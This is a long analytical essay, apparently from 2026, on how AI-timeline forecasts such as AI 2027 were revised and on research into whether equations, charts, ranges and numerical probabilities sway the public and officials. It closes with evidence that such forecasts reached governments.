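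Three months later the forecast dates were moving earlier. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons in April, including newer models and a shorter estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August the group described its timelines as little changed, though slightly shorter.

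In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a figure that high at under 4%. All the forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median forecast for an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, had been January 2030, so his expectations had moved at least two years earlier.

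If the 1.7 estimate is right, the model's Brier score on that question is at least 0.92. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so it is not yet certain that the unlikely event happened. Even if the chance that it did is only 50%, a 4% forecast has an expected score of 0.46, nearly twice that of a 50% guess. The group also estimates that the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the group still judged AI's effect on research to be well behind the scenario. Either that effect grew enormously in three months or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

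The group could not establish why its model had failed but used it again, keeping only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate, and got a median of February 2027. That date deserves little weight because the forecasters' own inputs had made those runs the least likely. The simpler extrapolations, which give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, are better evidence, although some rely on company staff's own reports of how much AI helps. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a commentary on the new forecasts, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

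None of this has proved Marcus wrong, because a revised forecast, like the earlier one he cited, is not an outcome. If AGI does not arrive by January 2029, his denial, read as a probability of 0%, will score a perfect 0, and a forecast of 20% will score 0.04. If it does arrive by then, the scores will be 1 and 0.64. Whether he was right that the scenario's reasoning was thin does not depend on any date.

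### Honest revision and weak models

The revisions reflect both the forecasters' honesty and the weakness of their models. Kokotajlo and Lifland have published dated forecasts for years, along with their errors, which is why anyone can criticise them in this detail. A forecaster who never revised would look steadier but would probably be ignoring evidence. However, much of the change in their forecasts in 2025 came from correcting the model. Because those corrections moved the forecast by several years, the original forecast did not justify much confidence.

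If a forecaster has used all the available evidence, the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. After April 2025, Kokotajlo moved his dates later three times in a row, then earlier three times in a row. Six revisions are too few to prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect from someone who adjusts too slowly and has to keep adjusting. Mowshowitz similarly argues that people should have made many of the November updates months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

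Adjusting forecasts for unknown model errors has not reliably improved them. Lifland distrusted the 2025 model and set his date later than the model's, and he was glad he had when corrections moved the model's date later too. In August 2026 he made a smaller adjustment in the same direction to the new model's date, but in November the evidence favoured earlier dates. Kokotajlo had meanwhile become slightly more confident because three methods gave similar results. Doubt about a model's form is a reason to widen the forecast range in both directions rather than move the whole forecast later.

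Policymakers can use the size of past revisions as a rough guide to how large the next one may be. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. The group's forecast dates from that day were obsolete six weeks later.

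A minister who started a programme because of the 2027 date, then shelved it when the papers reported a delay, would have had to reconsider twice by the time of the November forecast. Planning from the group's ranges would have left less to change, since the August ranges for the Automated Coder already ran from the first half of 2027 to 2030 or later. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is urgent, advises against any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally against any that fails if the crucial events come later. By that test, acting on an earlier figure was a mistake only if the action made sense for that year alone.

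## Do figures, charts and interactive tools persuade the public?

Most readers see an AI forecast years before anyone can check it, so they have to judge it by something other than its accuracy. Critics suspect that equations and charts influence that judgement by making weak estimates look well founded. Psychologists have tested this mostly outside AI, with research summaries, drug claims and official statistics.

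A figure can change a reader's mind because it carries evidence or because it merely looks scientific. Only the second produces an illusion of rigour. To isolate it, an experimenter has to add something that looks scientific but gives the reader no information.

### An equation with no meaning

In an experiment reported in *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American adults who had postgraduate degrees and had read research reports to read the abstracts of two published studies and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One study was about food sharing among islanders, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applicants. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random, announcing a mathematical model and giving an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols did not correspond to anything in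 either study.

Readers rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average. The gap had a standard deviation of 21 points across readers, so the average effect was about 0.22 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about 59% of readers would have favoured the abstract with the equation, compared with 50% if the equation had no effect. The average gap differed greatly between fields.

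| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |

Eriksson found no significant effect among readers with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. The result for medicine is only weak evidence that those readers were unaffected, because there were just 16 of them and the true gain could be anywhere from about −5 to 11 points. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect. Readers who had read more than 100 reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read 10 to 100.

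A lack of mathematical training would explain this pattern, but Eriksson did not test this, and the groups may have differed in other ways. He cited a similar result from 2008, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of behaviour more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. According to The Jury Expert's *Looks like science must be true* (2015), the neuroscience made explanations more satisfying only when they were otherwise poor. If equations work the same way, they would most improve people's opinion of weak forecasts.

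Eriksson's readers rated the quality of research but did not say whether they believed its conclusions, and a reader can admire a timeline model without accepting the date it predicts. Unlike Eriksson's equations, those in a timeline model have a function, so readers may be right to give the model some credit for them. But the experiment suggests that many educated readers give that credit without checking whether the equations justify it.

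### A chart that repeated the text

News reports about AI are more likely to include a chart than an equation. In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, then at Cornell University, published experiments, which Tal also described in The Jury Expert, in which even a chart that added no information seemed to persuade people. In the first, 61 people recruited online read that a new drug had reduced the occurrence of colds from 87% to 47%. About half also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. People who saw the chart rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.83 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.12 among the others. Of the 29 people who saw the chart, 28 said the drug would reduce illness, compared with 21 of the 31 who didn't see it.

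In a second experiment, 56 students gave average ratings of 5.75 with a chart and 4.66 without. The chart had more effect on students who expressed a stronger belief in science, so Tal and Wansink concluded that it persuaded by looking scientific. In a third experiment, 57 shoppers read about an anti-inflammatory drug. Those who also saw its chemical formula expected it to work for about six hours, and the others expected about four.

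Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, suspected that the chart had simply helped people understand the numbers. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking the students, about half an hour later, for the percentage by which the drug reduced illness. Both groups did about equally well, but the answer was the only round number in a short text, so students could have remembered it without understanding it. The sample was also too small to show that the groups were equal, since the true difference could have been up to 17 percentage points in one direction or 30 in the other.

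Dragicevic and Jansen repeated the two chart experiments in four new ones, with 623 people in total, and added a better test of understanding. They asked participants to imagine 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, and to estimate how many would still catch one with it. For a drug that cuts colds from 87% to 47%, the best answer is 11, because 47 is about 54% of 87, and 54% of 20 is about 11.

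The chart did not increase belief in the drug in any of the four experiments. In the first, 87% of people who saw the chart thought that the drug reduced illness, compared with 90% of those who didn't. In the fourth, whose participants were American like those in the original experiments, the chart reduced belief in the drug. The chart was no more persuasive to people with a stronger belief in science. The largest difference from the original results was among people who saw no chart. Tal and Wansink's students rated the plain text 4.7 on average, while participants in the first replication of that experiment rated it 6.5. The original gap may therefore have come more from the students' unusual doubts about the text than from the chart.

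The chart seemed to help people understand the numbers a little. In the first experiment, where the text spelled out every number in words, their errors were about 35% smaller with the chart. In the other three experiments, which also gave people without the chart the numbers as numerals, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Yeager, in *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher*, counted 13 retractions of Wansink's other work by September 2018. The chart paper had not been retracted when Discover revisited it in March 2018 in *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper*. Tal told the magazine that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had obtained the same results from one of his datasets. He had also reported a further experiment from the same laboratory, with 111 people, in which a chart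 raised ratings. Reanalysing the same data can confirm the calculations, but it cannot show that new participants would respond the same way, and Dragicevic and Jansen's participants did not.

METR's time-horizon chart, unlike a two-bar chart that repeats a sentence, shows results for many AI models over several years, which would be hard to convey in prose. A reader who finds it persuasive may therefore be responding to evidence. The greater danger is that readers misunderstand what its hours measure. A chart's effect may also depend on what the reader already believes. Dragicevic and Jansen cite earlier research in which charts persuaded people better than tables if they were neutral or already inclined to agree, while tables worked better on people inclined to disagree. Their own fourth experiment showed a similar pattern. If this holds for AI, a chart of rising capability will be least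 persuasive to the strongest sceptics of the trend.

### Does a range lower trust?

Forecasters may worry that readers will take a range of dates as a sign of ignorance. If readers do, forecasters have an incentive to be falsely precise, because naming a single year would gain them more trust than admitting doubt.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, here 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence warning that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the figure alone,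 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range barely changed trust in the people who produced the number. The result held for immigration, which divides British opinion. People who disliked immigration trusted the official figure less, but they reacted to the range much as everyone else did.

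Van der Bles and colleagues tested different versions of a live BBC News article about unemployment and surveyed 1,531 of its readers. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but did not trust it significantly less. Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect, so forecasters probably cannot convey doubt with that word alone.

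*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) included a forecast, whereas all the figures above described the present or the past. In May 2020 the researchers surveyed 2,309 British adults, some of whom read that Covid-19 was expected to kill about 591 people a day in the coming week. Others also saw the range, from 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or in the people who made it. In a separate survey, 10,519 people in 12 countries read about the share of older patients who needed hospital care. Adding a range lowered trust in that number by only 0.15 points on a seven-point scale.

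But the British readers who saw the range thought the death forecast no less certain than those who did not see it, although the top of the range was almost three times the bottom. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, readers' sense of its uncertainty also did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that, without further context, readers may not know whether a range is wide or narrow. A range may therefore do little to reduce trust in a forecaster partly because many readers take little notice of it.

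These results may not apply to the ranges that AI forecasters publish. Lifland's August 2026 range for the Automated Coder spanned more than four decades, and neither team tested a range that wide or a forecast that depends so heavily on judgement. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which a range around predicted Covid-19 deaths reduced general trust in scientists. Ranges did not increase trust in any of their own experiments, so forecasters should not expect to gain trust by publishing them. Readers have good reason to trust a date less after learning that it could be decades out.

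### Do closer dates raise support for policy?

Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested how forecast dates for AI affect public opinion in a survey experiment with 2,440 US adults in March 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read one of three texts or to join a control group that received no timeline. Each text said that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and gave one date for this "transformative AI", either 2026, 2030 or 2060. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

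UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports in its abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, or support for a universal basic income, retraining money or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a text, those readers were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but had the same policy preferences. The added concern may have come as much from the experts' warning as from any date.

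UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a distant date more credible. If so, a forecaster who names a very early year could lose credibility without making the audience feel more urgency. But their explanation is a guess made after seeing the results. A significant effect for 2060 but not for 2026 also does not show that the two dates had different effects, because the difference between them may be due to chance.

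The experiment would have detected a surge in support for a basic income, but it could have missed smaller effects, such as a shift of two or three percentage points. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the margin of error for comparing two of them on a yes-or-no question would be up to about 5.6 points. Participants also read one short text and answered immediately, so the experiment did not test what happens when people hear the same date for months from sources they trust. The texts were about jobs, and a forecast of catastrophe might affect people differently.

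Menon and Zhang's results nevertheless fit wider research in which making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies to reduce it. People who believe that AI will arrive soon may still dislike a basic income, or doubt that the government can run a retraining programme. The results give little support to campaigners who hope that early dates will mobilise the public, or to critics who fear that such dates will rush voters into supporting restrictions.

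### What a user of an AI model can change

Visitors to a website with sliders help produce the forecast they see. The AI Futures Project lets people adjust the inputs of the AI Futures Model and see how the forecast changes. Epoch AI's GATE tool is similar. It models how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth, and users can change, for example, how much computing power full automation would require.

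Visitors can change a model's inputs but not its basic structure. In the AI Futures Model, they can make the time horizon grow faster or slower, but they cannot replace its account of how coding, experiments and research taste produce progress. In GATE, they can raise the computing power needed for full automation, but they cannot remove the assumption that enough computing power, used efficiently enough, would achieve it. Sliders therefore show visitors how uncertain inputs affect the results but leave out most of the uncertainty about the model's structure, so someone who has tried every slider may believe they have explored every possibility.

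How solid a forecast seems also depends on which slider a visitor moves. With Kokotajlo's August 2026 inputs, the simple version of the coding-uplift method gives a wait of 21 months. Raising the target uplift from 20 to 40 adds only five months, while raising the doubling time from 5 months to 10 adds 21. A visitor who tried only the first change might conclude that the forecast is robust, and one who tried only the second might conclude that it is fragile. Kwa found that one of the 33 inputs in the full model can move the date by two decades, but a visitor would need to know which input to change to see this.

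Many visitors to an interactive forecasting tool may not change its settings. Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler, who studied a climate simulator, cite research on web simulations for teaching statistics in which many people looked at the display but did not change anything unless someone guided them. Such visitors would take the result of the default settings as the forecast. The newspapers that mistook Lifland's date for Kokotajlo's made a related error. A tool could reduce this risk by opening with several forecasters' settings side by side, or by asking visitors for their own inputs before showing any date.

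### What climate simulators teach

No published experiment appears to have tested whether tools like these change what people believe about AI. The nearest evidence comes from climate simulators, in which users choose policies and immediately see their effect on global temperature.

Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, studied C-ROADS, a simulator that calculates the climate effects of countries' emissions, as part of a role-play called World Climate. Participants act as delegates to UN climate talks, negotiate emission cuts and enter them into the simulator. Their first pledges usually fall short of the target, so they negotiate again. The study surveyed 2,042 participants from 39 sessions in eight countries, before and after their session.

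The share of participants who correctly identified the human cause of climate change rose from 74% to 85%, and the share who understood how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere rose from 33% to 50%. Their sense of urgency rose by 0.38 standard deviations, their intention to act by 0.28 and their hope by 0.20. People whose sense of urgency grew also tended to become more willing to act, but gains in knowledge were not associated with greater willingness. Americans who opposed government regulation of free markets gained at least as much as those who supported it.

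These gains are hard to attribute to the simulator itself, because the study had no control group and the sessions, which lasted up to three hours, also included a talk about climate change, speeches and bargaining. Some participants had chosen to attend. Only 42% of participants completed enough of the surveys for their answers to be analysed, and they may have been the most enthusiastic.

In *Simulating climate policies influences how laypersons evaluate the effectiveness of climate protection*, Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler (2024) tested the simulator separately from the role-play. They randomly assigned students at a German distance-learning university to one of four groups and analysed the answers of 249. Three groups spent eight minutes using En-ROADS, a related simulator with almost 30 settings for energy, the economy and other sectors, to find policies that would limit warming to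 1.5 °C. The control group spent the same time studying screenshots of a solution. All four groups therefore saw information from the same model, but only the En-ROADS users could change its settings.

En-ROADS users rated carbon pricing and new zero-carbon technology higher, and renewable subsidies and energy efficiency lower. Ratings differed for seven of the nine factors at the usual 5% significance level, far more than chance would normally produce, though none of the seven would pass a strict correction for testing nine factors at once. The users' opinions of real political proposals, their concern about the climate and their motivation to act did not change significantly. But the study could reliably detect only medium-sized effects, so it could have missed gains as small as those in World Climate.

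The largest difference was in confidence. En-ROADS users agreed much more strongly than the control group that such tools helped them tell effective climate policies from ineffective ones, though part of this difference is unsurprising because the control group had never used the tool. Users were also more likely to choose carbon dioxide removal as the most influential measure. Landmann and colleagues regard this as a possible false belief, because current technology can remove only small amounts. Users may have chosen it because the measures they tried in the simulator had little effect. Eight minutes with the simulator may therefore have made people more confident in their judgement of climate policies but worse at judging carbon dioxide removal.

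Climate Interactive, which develops En-ROADS, reports stronger effects from a role-play built around it. Its *New Study* (2025) summarises data from more than 1,200 participants. Many said the role-play led them to take climate action, and the study reports effects lasting for months. This is evidence of action, not just stated intentions, but it relies on participants' own accounts of what they did and why.

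Simulator designers do not yet know how much a model's quality affects what users learn. Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman (2026), in *Designing for impact*, treat the effect of a model's rigour and transparency on learning as a hypothesis for future research. If users respond mainly to moving sliders and watching the curves change, they could learn the conclusions of a careless model with a good interface as readily as those of a careful one.

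This possibility is more worrying for AI than for climate. C-ROADS closely reproduces climate records going back to 1850 and the projections of much larger climate models, so a user who accepts its results has probably learned something true. Nobody can yet say that of an AI timeline model, because its most important outputs concern events that have not happened. If users of an AI tool came to expect the dates it displayed, a trial would show that the tool persuades people, but not that they had learned anything true. A more useful trial would give people the same model with different default settings and measure how far their own forecasts followed the defaults, and whether using the sliders made them more or less certain.

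### Which claims survive

Readers without technical training tend to think more highly of research that contains an equation they cannot assess. The effect is small on average, and it is on judgements of quality, not on belief or behaviour. These experiments do not support the broader claim that people believe whatever comes with a chart or a number. The best-known evidence for that claim failed to replicate, and early dates for AI did not change Americans' views on policy.

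For official statistics and short-term forecasts, giving a range usually does little harm to a forecaster's credibility. A vague verbal warning reduces trust in a number more than a range does. Forecasters therefore have little reason to publish a single date to protect their reputation, but they cannot assume that a range will make readers appreciate how uncertain the date is.

Small average effects can also hide large effects on a few people. titotal was concerned about individuals who base life decisions on a timeline model, who would hardly show up in a survey of 2,440 adults. Such people may have spent weeks with a forecast and discussed it with friends who believe it, whereas the participants in these experiments spent a few minutes, or at most an afternoon. Experiments on the general public also cannot settle how a number affects an official who has to act on it.

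## How do officials respond to numerical probabilities?

Most of the evidence on how officials respond to probabilities comes from national security, where analysts have argued for decades over whether to state them as numbers. The National Intelligence Council's *The Iraq Estimate* (2007), a joint assessment of Iraq's future by the US intelligence agencies, used words such as "probably" and "unlikely". The council explained that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages.

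According to the illusion-of-rigour thesis, officials will mistake a guess for a scientific finding if it is given as a number, and will make worse decisions as a result. Researchers can test this because it is a claim about behaviour, but agencies relied on it long before anyone tested it.

### A trial of percentages in 1976

Marchio (2014) recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that the DIA had once tried using percentages itself. In January 1976 it began adding them to the judgements in some of its reports, along with a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources. It asked 750 readers for their views and received 128 replies. Most respondents favoured the percentages and said the numbers increased their confidence in the agency's judgement. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters, which the agency soon dropped.

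Those replies seem to reflect the illusion, because the percentages added no evidence. But only 17% of the readers replied, and some may have trusted the judgements more because they could now tell what the analysts meant. Several analysts in the trial warned that a percentage could suggest more precision than a hunch deserved. The practice faded in the late 1970s, and Marchio thinks a main reason was that the officials who had pushed for it left.

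Vague words can also cause problems. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal told President Obama that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered the best prospect for success. That could have been true whether the soldiers would raise the chance of success to 20% or to 80%. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now defines each probability term as a range of percentages. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80%. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an article by a former analyst in The Cipher Brief, argues that even this scale of seven ranges requires more precision than anyone can supply. The analyst, who had written or edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only a tiny percentage used the scale.

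### Words or percentages for a hostage rescue

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, put the thesis to a direct test. They reasoned that if numbers make evidence look stronger than it is, officials should behave differently in at least one of three ways:

- They should support risky actions more, because people hesitate to risk lives on information that seems shaky.
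- They should react more strongly in both directions, so that a good estimate makes a plan look better and a bad one makes it look worse.
- They should be less willing to wait for more information, because they think they already have enough.

The researchers wrote three fictional scenarios, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. They randomly assigned participants to read probabilities as words or as percentages. In the hostage scenario, the extremist group ISIS holds three American aid workers, probably in a compound in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive if so, while others read 65% and 80%. The researchers also varied how promising each plan looked. For example, the chance of finding the hostages in the compound was 50% in a pessimistic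 version, 65% in a neutral one and 80% in an optimistic one. Participants then rated their support for acting, and for waiting to learn more, on seven-point scales.

The participants included 407 officials on two advanced military courses and 1,458 members of the US public recruited online. Most of the officials were US officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. The 208 officials on one course read all three scenarios, while the 199 on the other read only the neutral hostage scenario.

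The 199 officials supported the rescue less when the probabilities were given as percentages rather than words (an average of 4.52 versus 5.33), and they supported waiting more (4.11 versus 3.14). Both differences are about half a standard deviation. The table compares the change in support for acting across the groups. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the format had no effect.

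| Group | Scenario | Change with percentages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 officials | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.81 | Below 0.001 |
| 208 officials | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.92 | 0.03 |
| 208 officials | All scenarios | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| 1,458 members of the public | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.98 | Below 0.001 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All scenarios | −0.45 | Below 0.001 |

None of the three predictions came true. Percentages did not significantly raise support for acting in any version of any scenario. Among the 208 officials, average support fell slightly. That fall could be due to chance, but the data are consistent with a true increase of at most about 0.2 points. Percentages also did not make promising plans more popular, and people who read percentages were more willing to wait, contrary to the prediction.

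The opposite claim, that numbers make officials cautious, has narrower support. Numbers made all three groups more cautious about the neutral hostage rescue, but the 208 officials showed no clear change on the drone strike or on military aid. Friedman and colleagues do not know why numbers lowered support. Confusion is an unlikely reason, since people who read percentages felt, if anything, slightly more confident in their choices. The drop may be partly because people could multiply the percentages. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are give an overall chance of 52%, which is much lower than "likely" and "very likely" suggest.

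Both versions of the scenarios stated that the analysts' judgements were subjective and rested on incomplete information, a warning that real briefings may lack. The experiment therefore shows that officials can read a percentage without being misled when it comes with such a warning, but they might react differently to the percentage alone.

### When officials make the estimates

Numbers did more harm when people had to produce them. In a second experiment, the same 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public judged how likely various statements were to be true, such as the claim that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven terms between "remote" and "almost certain". To compare the two sets of answers fairly, the researchers converted the words to numbers and rounded the percentages to the same seven values.

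Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse on average than those who used words, and members of the public 11% worse. The main reason was overconfidence. Officials' estimates averaged 26 percentage points from 50% when they used numbers and 19 when they used words. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the gap, and among people with better than median scores the format made no significant difference. The gap also depends on how one converts the words to numbers. With values from earlier research on what people mean by the words, the officials' gap shrank to 6%. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that people may avoid the terms at the ends of a verbal scale, which would make them look better calibrated than they are.

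Jeffrey Friedman's later and much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), analyses 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

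When a random subset of officials answered in words instead of numbers, the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Friedman concludes that the format made no meaningful difference to their biases. This weakens the 2017 result as an argument for vague language, because officials who avoid numbers are still overconfident and their errors are harder to detect.

Officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked half of them, for example, whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked the other half whether Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. An official who asks only "How likely is it that AI will automate AI research by 2030?" may therefore get a higher figure than one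 who also asks how likely it is not to.

About two minutes of training made officials' estimates more accurate. A randomly chosen group read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. This group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). Always answering 50% would still have scored better, and because each official took only one survey, it is not known whether the benefit lasted.

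These were quick answers to a survey, and finished intelligence work can instead be underconfident. Friedman cites a study that found this in 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit. Telling those analysts to be less certain would have made them less accurate. Similarly, other officials' overconfidence is not by itself a reason to discount a published AI forecast. The forecasts of AI progress that people have been able to check erred in both directions.

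### Probability is not the same as confidence

In 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. They might have meant that this was 90% likely, or that it was 60% likely and most analysts agreed. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish probability, the chance that a statement is true, from analytic confidence, the soundness of the analyst's basis for estimating that chance. For example, a commentator who has not studied an election might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled pack is also 50%, but only the figure for the card has a sound basis.

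ODNI forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse them. But a research note by the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, found that both analysts and their readers still confused the two. It also reported a complaint that the labels "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence themselves give a false sense of precision.

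Friedman and Zeckhauser think a single confidence level is too vague because it mixes three things that can each matter to a decision: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how much further study could change the estimate. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But he could find no other part of that programme, so he gave the judgement with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy required an imminent threat.

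President Obama ordered the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan without being certain that bin Laden was there. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. By then analysts had run out of practical ways to learn more, and delay gave the occupants more time to leave.

Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 officials three scenarios to see whether they use these distinctions. Each scenario included a probability and a short statement on each of the three aspects of confidence, all varied at random. The officials responded to each of these elements. The table shows their average support for delaying action, on a seven-point scale.

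| | Analysts disagree substantially | Analysts disagree little |
|---|---|---|
| Further study could change the estimate | 5.32 | 5.19 |
| Further study would probably not change it | 5.01 | 4.31 |

When further study could change the estimate, officials wanted to wait whether or not the analysts agreed. When further study was unlikely to help, disagreement among them still raised support for delay by 0.70 points. Such delay may be reasonable for a drone strike, but in AI policy it could keep a government from acting while officials wait for a consensus that more research will not produce.

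### Do the findings apply to AI forecasts?

Friedman and colleagues say that their results do not directly apply outside national security. One difference is that a raid would show within hours whether the hostages are in the compound, while an official may have left office before anyone can check an AI timeline.

Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that confidence in an estimate can be low in one sense and high in another. On long-range questions, such as whether the United States and China will go to war, the evidence is thin and opinions differ, but further study is unlikely to change the estimate in time to matter. Probabilities of human extinction from AI fit this description, since months of debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed few minds. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of AI timelines, however, moved by years between August and November 2026, so a minister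 who waits a few months may learn something useful about timelines but probably little about the risk of extinction. A briefing that attaches "low confidence" to both would hide this difference.

The source of the number may also matter, though none of these experiments varied it. In the scenarios, the estimates came from the government's own analysts, and ODNI forbids them from shaping their assessments to favour a policy. Many AI forecasts come from companies that sell AI or groups that campaign about it. An official might discount an advocate's percentage as a sales pitch, or might accept it because nobody in the ministry can produce another estimate.

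The closest evidence on advocates is about what gets legislators' attention. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on US state legislators. Working with a think tank, the researchers emailed messages about AI to more than 7,300 legislative offices and recorded who followed links or signed up for a webinar. Stories drew as much engagement as expert information did. However, expert information is not the same as a probability, and opening a link does not show that a legislator would vote for a law.

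Officials may also overlook how wide a forecast's range is. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) gave policymakers, practitioners and researchers results from studies of development programmes. Participants changed their views more after good news than after bad news, and the width of the confidence interval made relatively little difference. If ministers read AI forecasts in the same way, they will treat a median forecast of 2030 much the same whether the range spans four years or 40 years.

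Even the finding about caution is hard to apply to AI policy. In the hostage scenario, acting meant sending soldiers into danger, so officials who became more cautious preferred to wait. Officials might also become more cautious on reading that an AI milestone has a 40% chance of arriving before 2030. The experiments don't show whether they would then introduce safeguards early because they fear the technology, or postpone them because they fear the consequences of a mistaken rule.

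## Where have AI forecasts reached governments?

Interviews, transcripts and official documents show that several AI forecasts have reached governments since 2025, but they rarely show that a forecast made a difference. In experiments, researchers show officials a probability directly, whereas in government a forecast has to reach officials and then compete with everything else they see and hear.

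### Four levels of influence

A forecast can influence a government to different degrees, and the stronger claims need stronger evidence.

| Level | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | An official reads the forecast or hears it in a briefing | The official's own statement, or a record of the briefing |
| Cited | Someone uses the forecast in a speech, a hearing or an official document | The transcript or the document |
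| Agenda | A government takes up a question it would otherwise have left alone | Evidence that the forecast prompted the hearing, bill or inquiry, such as the sponsor's explanation |
| Decision | A government does something it would otherwise not have done | Records of the officials' reasons, or features of the decision that only the forecast explains |

It is hard to establish whether a forecast reached the agenda or decision level, because that depends on what would have happened without it. A bill that appears a month after a famous forecast may have been in preparation for a year. Governments can also skip levels. A minister may act on a forecast that only an adviser has read, or quote a forecast date to support a policy the government had already chosen.

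### The vice president and AI 2027

The best-known official to have read an AI forecast is the US vice president, JD Vance. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027* for his podcast, under the title *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Vance appeared on the podcast soon afterwards and told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He did not name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, and Axios' *First look* later reported as fact that he had read it.

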